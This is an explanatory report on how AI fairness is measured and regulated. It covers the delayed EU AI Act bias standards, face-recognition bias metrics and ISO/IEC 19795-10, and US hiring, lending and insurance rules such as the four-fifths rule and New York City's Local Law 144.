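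The draft has missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's first request, and Commission officials have blamed much of the delay across the AI standards on a shortage of technical expertise. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two standards bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft had a positive enquiry result, the bodies could publish it without the usual final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The bodies might therefore publish a standard without fixing a flaw that a patients' group had spotted in the draft.

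Lawmakers have also delayed the legal deadlines. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's own list, which includes hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product laws, such as medical devices. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, sets out both dates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to allow standards to be ready before the requirements take effect. The bias standard could still meet the 2027 date, but with only weeks to spare if it takes as long as the quality management standard, which took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation.

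### Who should decide what counts as fair

Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act leaves difficult questions about values to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies can settle the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek consensus among groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The resulting standard could also be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many settings in which companies use AI.

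Critics also object to who takes part. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the tech industry dominates the committees and is writing the rules for its own products. The fees and time required favour large companies, and Gornet and Maxwell note that industry is the largest group of stakeholders in ISO, whose standards often become European ones. CEN and CENELEC reply that their AI committee has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including charities, small firms and academics. But even with wide participation, a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting has more say over the text than a charity that sends occasional comments.

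Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. She also suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether a private committee should define unfair bias.

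There is still a good case for leaving detail to standards. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that legislators can't supply every answer in a fast-moving technical field, and that standards bodies can draw on more expertise and revise their work more quickly. Standards also give companies legal certainty and a way to cooperate across borders. Davis and Schmidt concede that the arrangement is easier to criticise than to replace. Without a standard, each company would interpret the Act's wording on bias for itself, which would give industry even more freedom.

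Gornet and Maxwell think technical standards can encourage good practice but can't certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because whether someone has suffered discrimination depends on the circumstances and is for a court to decide. European standards law was not designed to certify compliance with these rights either. The regulation that governs standardisation refers to health, safety and the environment but not to fundamental rights. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a replacement for that regulation.

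Much of the disagreement would ease if committees wrote the rules for measurement and left bodies that answer to the public to set the acceptable limits. A committee of engineers and statisticians has the expertise to specify how a hospital should calculate the gap in false-negative rates between groups, how many patients it needs in each group and how to report the uncertainty. But deciding that a 5-point gap is acceptable means deciding how many more sick patients from one group may go without help, and statistical expertise gives nobody special authority over that. The committee would still have some influence over whose interests count, because reporting false negatives but not false positives would favour some patients over others. It could limit that influence by requiring the full confusion matrix for every group.

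## Face recognition as an industry that standardised its measures

A technical committee has written rules for measuring differences between groups in face recognition, but has left regulators and buyers to set the acceptable limits. The rules were published after four years of work as standard 19795-10 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which covers biometric systems, those that recognise people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. Researchers in Switzerland and the US had proposed rival formulas, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

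### Two kinds of error

A face recognition algorithm turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a match. Verification compares one photo with another, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches for one face among many, as when police look for a suspect in a database.

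Testers count two errors:

False match rate (FMR) = wrong matches / comparisons of two different people

False non-match rate (FNMR) = missed matches / comparisons of two photos of the same person

The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are the false-positive and false-negative rates from earlier sections, except that testers count pairs of photos instead of people. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and operators almost always choose one that makes false matches much rarer than missed ones. A missed match may keep a traveller waiting at the gate, while a false match can let in an impostor or lead police to the wrong person. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) mentions three wrongful arrests that came to light in the US in the summer of 2020, all of Black men.

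Comparisons between groups require the same threshold for everyone. *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020), from the Swiss research institute Idiap, gives an invented example of an unfair system that looks fair on the usual accuracy curves. Those curves plot one error rate against the other and leave out the threshold, so two groups can have identical curves even if one needs a stricter threshold to reach the same FMR. A border gate has only one threshold, and the group that needs a stricter one would have a higher FMR.

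NIST, the US standards institute, has run public tests of face recognition since 2000. Its 2019 study of demographic effects tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. The study reported error rates for each group and found differences between groups in most of the algorithms. That left buyers with a lot of figures to read, so researchers looked for ways to summarise them.

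### Four summaries

Idiap proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which uses differences:

FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

The highest rate is the worst group's, and the lowest is the best group's. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false matches count relative to missed matches. A score of 1 means there are no differences between groups.

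NIST's Inequity Rate (IR) uses ratios:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Here 1 means no differences, and the score has no upper limit. One group with an unusually low rate can make it enormous, so NIST later favoured a more stable version, which it calculates separately for each type of error:

Worst over geometric mean = highest rate / geometric mean of all groups' rates

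The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product.

Howard and colleagues' own proposal borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ:

G = [n / (n − 1)] × [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j] / (2n² × average rate)

They call the weighted total the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

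GARBE = α × G for the FMRs + (1 − α) × G for the FNMRs

A score of 0 means that every group has the same rates, and 1 means that all the errors fall on one group.

### A test on 126 algorithms

To test the summaries on real data, Howard and colleagues copied by hand NIST's published error rates for 126 algorithms, broken down into eight groups by race and sex. They judged the summaries by three criteria. Both types of error should affect the score sensibly at ordinary weights. The score should have clear reference points, such as a minimum and maximum. Testers should also be able to calculate it when a group has no errors.

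| Measure | Both errors count sensibly | Clear reference points | Works with zero errors | Scores at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | No | Yes | Yes | Over 95% of them between 0.9 and 1 |
| IR | Yes | No | No | 2.4 to 26.4 |
| GARBE | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.17 to 0.62 |

Differences in FMR can have almost no effect on the FDR, as one algorithm in the data shows. Its FNMR ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across groups, and its FMR from 0.001% to about 0.05%. With equal weights, its FDR is 0.974. The differences in FMR account for less than 1% of the shortfall from 1, although the worst group's FMR was about 50 times the best group's. A buyer would have to set α to about 0.99 for the two types of error to count equally. Both types contribute visibly to the algorithm's IR, which is about 16.

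The researchers drew their criteria from the strengths of the two rival measures and designed GARBE to meet them, so it is not surprising that it did. Other teams have since found some support for it. Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, applied the three measures to five speaker-recognition systems, using 72 speakers of nine nationalities. At a strict threshold they could calculate the IR for only one system, because each of the other four had no false matches for at least one nationality. GARBE again met all three criteria. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) tested measures on constructed cases and found none in which GARBE failed. It warned, however, that GARBE measures the spread between groups, not each group's distance from a reference point, so it may not suit every definition of fairness.

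GARBE is also open to manipulation. Howard and colleagues give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If a vendor merges the first two, the counts become 10 and 10 and the coefficient falls to 0. Howard and colleagues recommend that testers always state how they formed the groups.

An algorithm that never declares a match gets a perfect fairness score, so Howard and colleagues advise buyers to compare fairness and accuracy together. A buyer can discard any algorithm that another one beats on both, which left nine of the 126 candidates. The most accurate of the nine missed 0.22% of true matches and had a GARBE of 0.54 (lower is fairer), while another missed 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. The buyer still has to decide whether the fairer score is worth the extra missed matches.

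### Difference against ratio

As with selection rates, the result can depend on whether testers use differences or ratios. Suppose they test two systems on the same four groups.

| | System X | System Y | Which looks fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR in three groups | 0.001% | 1% | |
| FMR in the fourth group | 0.01% | 2% | |
| Largest difference | 0.009 points | 1 point | X |
| Largest ratio | 10 | 2 | Y |
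| Worst over geometric mean | 5.6 | 1.7 | Y |
| Gini coefficient, without the n / (n − 1) factor | 0.52 | 0.15 | Y |

Y scores better on three of the four summaries, but X makes fewer errors in every group. In a million comparisons of different people from the fourth group, X would make 100 false matches and Y would make 20,000.

The ratio still matters to people in the fourth group, especially when police search a database. Suppose the algorithm compares a person's photo with those of 10,000 other people from the same group, and its errors are independent. With system X, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% for someone from the first three groups and 63% for someone from the fourth. This gap is hard to see from the difference in false match rates, which is only 0.009 percentage points. With system Y, the chance is practically 100% for every group, so the search is useless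 even though the groups are treated equally.

Much of the conflict disappears if testers first set each system's threshold so that all systems have the same overall FMR, as NIST does. Suppose the average across the four groups is 0.003% for both systems, and the ratios stay at 10 and 2. The worst group's FMR is then 0.0092% with X and 0.0048% with Y, so Y is better on both the difference and the ratio. In practice, Y's ratio might well grow at a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold would probably also make Y miss more matches, so a buyer needs to see the FNMR too. The difference and the ratio can still conflict for FNMR, because systems with the same overall FMR can have very different FNMRs.

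### Four years to a standard

The biometrics committee of ISO and IEC wrote guidance on where bias comes from before it began work on how to test for it, according to its *SC 37 Business Plan 2023* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37, 2024). *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, a November 2022 presentation (Vemury and Howard, 2022), sets out the early steps of the testing work and the number of comments on each draft. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 19795-10* gives the date of the later draft.

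| Date | Step | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Project registered | |
| May 2021 | First working draft | 47 |
| December 2021 | Second working draft | 68 |
| May 2022 | Third working draft | 101 |
| August 2022 | Fourth working draft | 93 |
| September 2023 | Draft standard | |
| September 2024 | Unanimous approval | |
| October 2024 | Publication | |
| January 2025 | Revision registered | |

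Vemury and Howard's slides describe aggregate measures, which combine false matches with missed matches, as "now deprecated". Examples include FDR, IR and GARBE. The published standard defines the term "aggregate equitability measure" but puts the calculations in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. The formulas in the main text each cover one type of error. For two groups, they are the difference and the ratio. For more than two, they are the worst rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient.

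This separation probably made agreement easier. Anyone who combines the two errors has to choose α, which sets how many missed suspects are as bad as one wrongful arrest. The right value differs between a phone and a police database, but engineers can agree on how to calculate a Gini coefficient without choosing one.

Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* reports that Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard of the Maryland Test Facility edited the standard. Both had helped develop GARBE. The contributors also included Patrick Grother of NIST, academics and a researcher from the biometrics company Idemia. The inventors of competing measures therefore worked on the same text. Its main part contains both NIST's preferred ratio and the Gini coefficient from Howard and colleagues' proposal.

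### What the standard settles

The standard gives testers a common vocabulary. For example, it defines "false positive differential performance" as the difference in false-positive error rates between groups, calculated as either a subtraction or a ratio. Vendors who quote the figure therefore have to say which they used.

Testers must also write a plan before they start, specifying the groups, the performance measures, the formulas for comparing them, the size of difference that the test should be able to detect and the sample sizes needed. This resembles the pre-registration that Meding and Hagendorff recommend.

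The rules for labelling people are unusually specific. Testers who include sex must establish it by self-report or DNA analysis and document which they used. They should not guess someone's group from the photo under test, because a flaw in the photo, such as ISO/IEC's example of a lens that distorts the width of a face, could then affect both the label and the match. The standard also covers choosing a threshold, calculating uncertainty and reporting results for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which follows the standard, applies one threshold to all groups and reports each group's FMR and FNMR, from which a reader can calculate any of the four summaries.

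The standard "does not specify what constitutes an acceptable amount of differential performance", but suggests that regulators or purchasing rules can do so using its formulas. Buyers and researchers therefore still write their own criteria. For example, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), done in partnership with the US General Services Administration, used its own statistical definition of an "inequitable" product.

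In October 2026, NIST began requiring newcomers to its identification test to first meet a minimum accuracy in verification, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports. Standardised measurement has not by itself closed the gaps between groups. A month earlier, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that they persisted in NIST's latest verification results.

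The standard also offers no guidance on what causes a gap, and it excludes software that estimates age or emotion from a face. The biometrics committee wants further work on the parts around the recognition engine, such as cameras, image-quality checks and the detection of masks or other attacks, because these can also work less well for some groups. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) adapts the Gini coefficient for image-quality checks. ISO/IEC registered a revision of the standard on 20 January 2025, less than four months after publication, with the same scope.

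Researchers have only partly converged on the standard's measures. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition* treats them as primary and strongly discourages the older practice of reporting the average and spread of accuracy across groups, but still reports those figures for comparison with earlier work. Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, object that all the measures based on error rates depend on one threshold, where an accurate system makes so few errors that a few blurred photos could look like demographic bias. They propose an index that compares whole distributions of similarity scores and gives extra weight to the extremes. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) presents research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing why no single metric can reliably assess bias.

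### NIST's table

NIST publishes several metrics side by side instead of relying on one. Its *FRTE Demographics* has one table for false matches and another for missed matches, with a row for each algorithm. NIST does not combine the two, because their relative importance depends heavily on the application.

For false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%. The table shows the lowest and highest group FMRs and the ratio between them. It also gives the highest FMR divided by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean, a logarithmic measure of spread, and the Gini coefficient. Further columns compare particular groups, such as women with men, people over 65 with young adults, and people born in East Africa with people born in Eastern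 Europe. Each row also includes an overall false non-match rate (FNMR), so that readers can look at the more accurate algorithms first.

The table for missed matches uses airport photos of medium quality because poor photography is a common cause of that error. A camera that underexposes dark skin or doesn't adjust for a very tall person can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) for some groups. False matches differ between groups even when the photos are good, which makes them better evidence about the algorithm.

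A full table of results makes selective claims easier to check. In 2022 the vendor Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for its Black and White test groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that in NIST's test that July, the algorithm's false match rate for the worst group was 20.63 times the geometric mean, which shows that large differences remained between other groups. Vendors' ratios ranged from just over 6 to over 300. For missed matches, the ratio was between 1 and 2 for almost all vendors, and 1.01 for Corsight.

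At the time, NIST was consulting on a draft report that added two criteria to Howard and colleagues' three. The report found no measure that suited its results perfectly, but worst over geometric mean was the leading candidate. One difficulty was that a measure could penalise an algorithm with almost no errors in one group and very few in another, compared with an algorithm that made more errors in both.

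### One name, several Gini coefficients

Another problem is that researchers calculate the Gini coefficient differently. Howard and colleagues, like Chouchane and colleagues, multiply by n / (n − 1) because the basic formula cannot reach 1 when there are few groups. Solano and colleagues leave this factor out but still call the result GARBE. NIST describes its column as the mean absolute difference across groups divided by the mean, which, taken literally, is twice the basic formula.

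| Version | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Multiplied by n / (n − 1) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| NIST's description, taken literally | 1.04 | 0.30 |

All three versions rank the two systems in the same order, because both have four groups. With a pass mark of 0.6, however, X would pass under the basic formula and fail under the others. Without the correction, results for different numbers of groups are not comparable, because the highest possible value is 0.75 for four groups and 0.5 for two.

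### Models that look fair because they fail everyone

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, March 2026) shows how these choices affect results. The Idiap researchers tested nine small open models that accept both images and text. They showed each model pairs of faces and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both faces belonged to the same person. They dropped one model that gave only two different scores.

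On the Racial Faces in-the-Wild dataset, the most accurate model was FaceLLM-8B, the only one with special training on faces. Its equal error rate, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 29%. Another model, Ovis1.5, had a rate of 49%, about the same as chance. Ovis1.5 nevertheless had the best Gini coefficient for false matches, 0.020 against 0.293 for FaceLLM, because it performed almost equally badly for every group. With a separate threshold for each group, Ovis1.5's error rates ran from 45% for Asian faces to 53% for African faces. FaceLLM was more accurate for every group, with rates from 21% to 35%, and its highest rate was also for African faces.

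The same thing happened on a second dataset, IJB-C, with thresholds that gave an FMR of 10%. The model with the lowest Gini coefficient across ethnic groups (0.068) recognised only 40% of true matches, while FaceLLM, with a coefficient of 0.099, recognised 98%. But accuracy and fairness don't always conflict. At its equal-error threshold on this dataset, FaceLLM had the lowest error rate and the smallest gap in false matches between men and women.

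Ratios stopped being usable at strict thresholds. At an FMR of 0.1% on IJB-C, the ratio between ethnic groups was infinite for every model that could reach the threshold, because at least one group had practically no false matches. The smallest group had only about 670 comparisons, so the expected number of false matches was less than one. Vemury and Howard listed zero error rates as an open question for the standard in 2022, and the question remains open for small test sets.

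Öztürk and colleagues also concluded that gaps between men and women were consistently smaller than gaps between ethnic groups. Their evidence includes the highest Gini coefficients at an FMR of 10%, 0.123 for sex and 0.172 for ethnicity. However, they used the basic formula, which doesn't correct for the number of groups, and compared two sexes with four ethnic groups. Applying the n / (n − 1) correction reverses the order, giving 0.246 for sex and 0.229 for ethnicity. The highest ratios, 1.65 for sex and 2.92 for ethnicity, still support their conclusion, although the largest ratio also tends to grow with the number of groups.

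The group with the highest error rate also depended on the dataset. It was White faces for five of the eight models on IJB-C, and African faces for all eight on Racial Faces in-the-Wild. Even with a standard formula, results are not comparable if each vendor chooses its own photos.

### Why this industry could agree

Standardising measures was easier for face recognition than for most industries. Whether two photos show the same person is a matter of fact, and testers can establish it without relying on the judgement of a doctor, a lender or the police. The rival formulas also share a definition of perfect fairness. If every group has the same error rates, the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. The formulas differ only in how they score departures from equality. Equalised odds and predictive parity, by contrast, usually can't both hold when base rates differ, so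 a committee choosing between them has to agree on a goal as well as a formula.

NIST's tests also helped, because vendors from around the world submitted their algorithms to one tester, which ran them all on the same photos. Researchers could try the formulas on 126 algorithms and see, for example, that almost every FDR was above 0.9. Without those data, they might have found each proposal's weaknesses only after it was in the standard. There was also outside pressure. In 2021 the EU proposed a law that would require audits of biometric systems for discriminatory effects, and the US Federal Trade Commission told companies to test their algorithms for discrimination, but nobody had a standard way to do it.

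Finally, the committee left open how to weigh false matches against missed ones and how large a gap was acceptable, so its members could approve the text unanimously without agreeing on either question.

Voice and fingerprint recognition share most of these advantages, and the standard already covers them. Speech transcription is another good candidate, because testers can check a transcript against what the speaker said and compare error rates between accents. Sirotin has suggested that the standard could help measure bias in other applications of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*.

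Medical imaging is partly comparable to face recognition. Biopsies and later check-ups can show who had cancer, so hospitals could agree on how to report missed cases and false alarms. But cancer is more common in some groups than others, and doctors also care about how many of the flagged patients are ill, so the conflict between metrics returns. Readmission tools are even harder to standardise, since a patient who can't afford to return to hospital counts as a success.

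Lenders and employers lack face recognition's most basic advantage, which is knowing the correct answer for every case. A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and an employer never learns how rejected candidates would have done the job. They can still compare selection rates across groups, because that doesn't require knowing these outcomes.

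## What happens when a rule fixes the metric: hiring, lending and insurance

US employers have had an official formula for comparing selection rates since 1978, when four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. New York City, Colorado and Singapore have since taken different approaches to the same problem, and the results show the effects of turning a metric into a rule.

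### The four-fifths rule

The regulation, as reprinted by the EEOC (2024), uses the disparate-impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below the threshold.

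Employers compare men with women, and five racial and ethnic groups with one another. They can generally leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the local labour force. They don't have to compare combinations such as Black women, because the agencies thought a neutral procedure that passed the separate race and sex comparisons was unlikely to harm a subgroup.

An employer that fails the four-fifths test isn't automatically guilty of discrimination, but it has to validate the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. An employer that passes usually doesn't have to do this. Because validation is technical and expensive, employers had a strong incentive to stay above 80%, as *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out.

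### Small and large samples

The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. The first two rows below are Raghavan and Kim's example of two firms, and the third enlarges that example. The last row is the agencies' illustration of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, assuming 1,000 people in each group.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | Flagged? | What the numbers support |
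|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes | Almost nothing, since one different hire reverses the result |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes | Weak evidence, with about a 10% probability of a gap this large by chance |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | Yes | Strong evidence of a real difference |
| 1,000 | 96% and 90% | 0.94 | No | Strong evidence that one group is rejected 2.5 times as often |

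The four-fifths rule often produces false positives in small samples. If an employer selects 20% of applicants regardless of group, and 50 people from each of two groups apply, one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants per group, this happens about 1% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also reports frequent false positives in simulations where the groups did not differ.

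The agencies anticipated both problems. Their guidelines allow exceptions when numbers are small, and smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The agencies still preferred the ratio as a first check because significance tests can miss large differences in small samples. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.50, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

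### What the ratio proves in court

The four-fifths rule was never a legal definition of discrimination. Courts decide disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity.

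The ratio matters only at the first step, and even there a ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which courts found a ratio below 80% unconvincing because the sample was small, and others in which a ratio above 80% did not protect the employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), for example, about 98.7% of Black police officers and 99.7% of White officers passed a hair drug test. The ratio was 0.99, but the court accepted the difference as enough for the first step because it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

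A vendor is therefore wrong about the law if it advertises a hiring tool as legally compliant because its ratio is 0.81. The ratio is still useful for describing the tool's results if the vendor also reports the counts.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City adopted the ratio without the 80% threshold. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the same ratio as under the federal guidelines. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one.

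The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity and, unlike the federal guidelines, combinations of them. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The city can fine employers that fail to audit, publish or notify up to $500 for a first violation and more for later ones. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has still complied.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, and they don't have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the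 law.

Official checks have not resolved the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Some employers don't publish their ratios partly because an employer with a poor ratio risks a discrimination lawsuit if it publishes and only a modest fine if it doesn't. The published ratios are therefore probably better than average, which makes them unreliable for estimating how biased hiring tools are in general. To get representative results, a field would have to require every vendor to submit them, including vendors that consider themselves exempt.

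### Lending and the search for a better model

Lenders also use the selection-rate ratio, which they usually call the adverse impact ratio. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the usual metrics in housing, along with demographic parity and standardised differences between groups' average scores. The groups are mainly racial and ethnic, and lenders often have to infer an applicant's group for loans other than mortgages.

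The search for a less discriminatory algorithm is more distinctive of lending. After finding a gap, a lender looks for a model that predicts default about as well but produces less disparity. Suppose a lender's model approves 65% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.69. If another model is equally accurate and approves 65% and 52%, the ratio rises to 0.80, and the lender has little business reason to keep the first model.

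Such models can exist because different combinations of inputs and settings often predict equally well overall but make different mistakes. Samad and colleagues distinguish a vertical search, which adjusts the settings of one type of model, from a horizontal search, which compares types. They recommend the horizontal search as a cheap first step for lenders with few resources. In earlier work, members of the same group used a training method that reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without losing accuracy.

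This approach avoids a universal pass mark, but people still have to agree on what counts as equally accurate. When the fair-lending monitorship of the online lender Upstart ended in 2024, the company and its independent monitor still disagreed about whether an alternative model with smaller disparities performed well enough to adopt.

Missing outcomes make the comparison harder. Lenders sometimes use reject inference, which uses accepted applicants' repayment to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Huang and colleagues warn that this can magnify bias. If accepted Black borrowers defaulted more often because they had been given predatory terms, the estimates would make rejected Black applicants look riskier too.

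### Testing insurance in Colorado

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The law left the details of testing to the state's insurance regulator, which published a draft rule for life insurance in September 2023.

The draft told insurers to infer applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, adjusting for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. As with the four-fifths rule, a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, would be a reason to investigate. The insurer would then have to test which outside data contributed to the gap and correct any unfair discrimination it found.

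A fixed limit can give the wrong result when the group labels are estimates. If inferred race distorted life insurance gaps as much as it distorted the car insurance gaps that Xin and colleagues studied, a true gap of 4% for Black applicants would appear as 5.1% and trigger an investigation. A true gap of 5.2% for Hispanic applicants would appear as 4.9% and not trigger one.

### Singapore's voluntary method

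Singapore's financial industry agreed on a procedure although no law required it to. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. It then convened Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies, to work out how firms could check their systems against those principles. The consortium tested its method on uses such as credit scoring, marketing and insurance underwriting, and released open-source software.

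Under the Veritas method, a firm states what a system is for, identifies who could be harmed, chooses a fairness metric suited to that harm and examines the trade-off with business goals. The method helps firms choose a metric and requires them to justify the choice, but it doesn't impose a single metric or pass mark. Two banks can follow it and publish numbers that can't be compared, or publish nothing. Veritas shows that competitors can agree on a process when a regulator brings them together, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on a formula or on a limit that some of them would fail.

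| Rule or method | Metric | Groups | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring guidelines | Ratio of selection rates, flagged below 0.80 | Sex, and five racial and ethnic groups | The employer has to validate the procedure |
| Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection rates, or of shares above the median score | Sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations | None under this law |
| US lending practice | Approval ratio and standardised score differences | Mainly race and ethnicity, also sex and age | The lender looks for a less discriminatory model |
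| Colorado's 2023 draft | Adjusted gaps in approvals and premiums | Inferred race and ethnicity | Further tests, then correction |
| Veritas | Chosen and justified by the firm | Those the firm identifies as at risk | None, because the method is voluntary |

### Tuning a model to the metric

Fixing the metric stops developers from choosing one that favours their system after the test, but it also gives them a target to optimise. An employer can raise its ratio without treating anyone better. Suppose it hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. If an advertisement then attracts 50 more men and the employer hires none of them, the men's rate falls to 20% (30 of 150) and the ratio rises to 1. The federal guidelines recognise that recruitment can distort the ratio in this way, but a benchmark that receives only the final ratio can't detect it.

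Local Law 144's median rule has a different gap, which is that it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. A tool could place half of the men and half of the women above the median, for an impact ratio of 1, but put 15% of men and 5% of women in the top tenth. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

The result also depends on the stage at which the metric is applied. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the higher final promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the test, because the people the test had eliminated never got a chance at promotion. The federal guidelines, by contrast, usually let employers skip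 checking the individual stages if the overall result passes.

Experiments with trained models show similar effects. Kearns, Neel and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2019) that models trained to be fair on each attribute separately could still be substantially unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, methods that reduced one fairness gap tended to increase another. Both results can occur without bad intentions, because nothing in the optimisation protects a group or an error rate that the objective leaves out.

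A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model by testing many may pick one whose gap is small only in the test data, a problem Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) call "D-hacking". If 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest measured gap will average about 4.4 points. Errors on a shared test set are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. Testing the chosen model on new data would expose the difference between its measured and true gaps.

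Raghavan and Kim conclude that parity tests can help diagnose discrimination after the fact but are more problematic as the target during development. At that stage, developers have information that courts later lack. Raghavan and Kim want auditors to use that information to combine parity tests with other measures.

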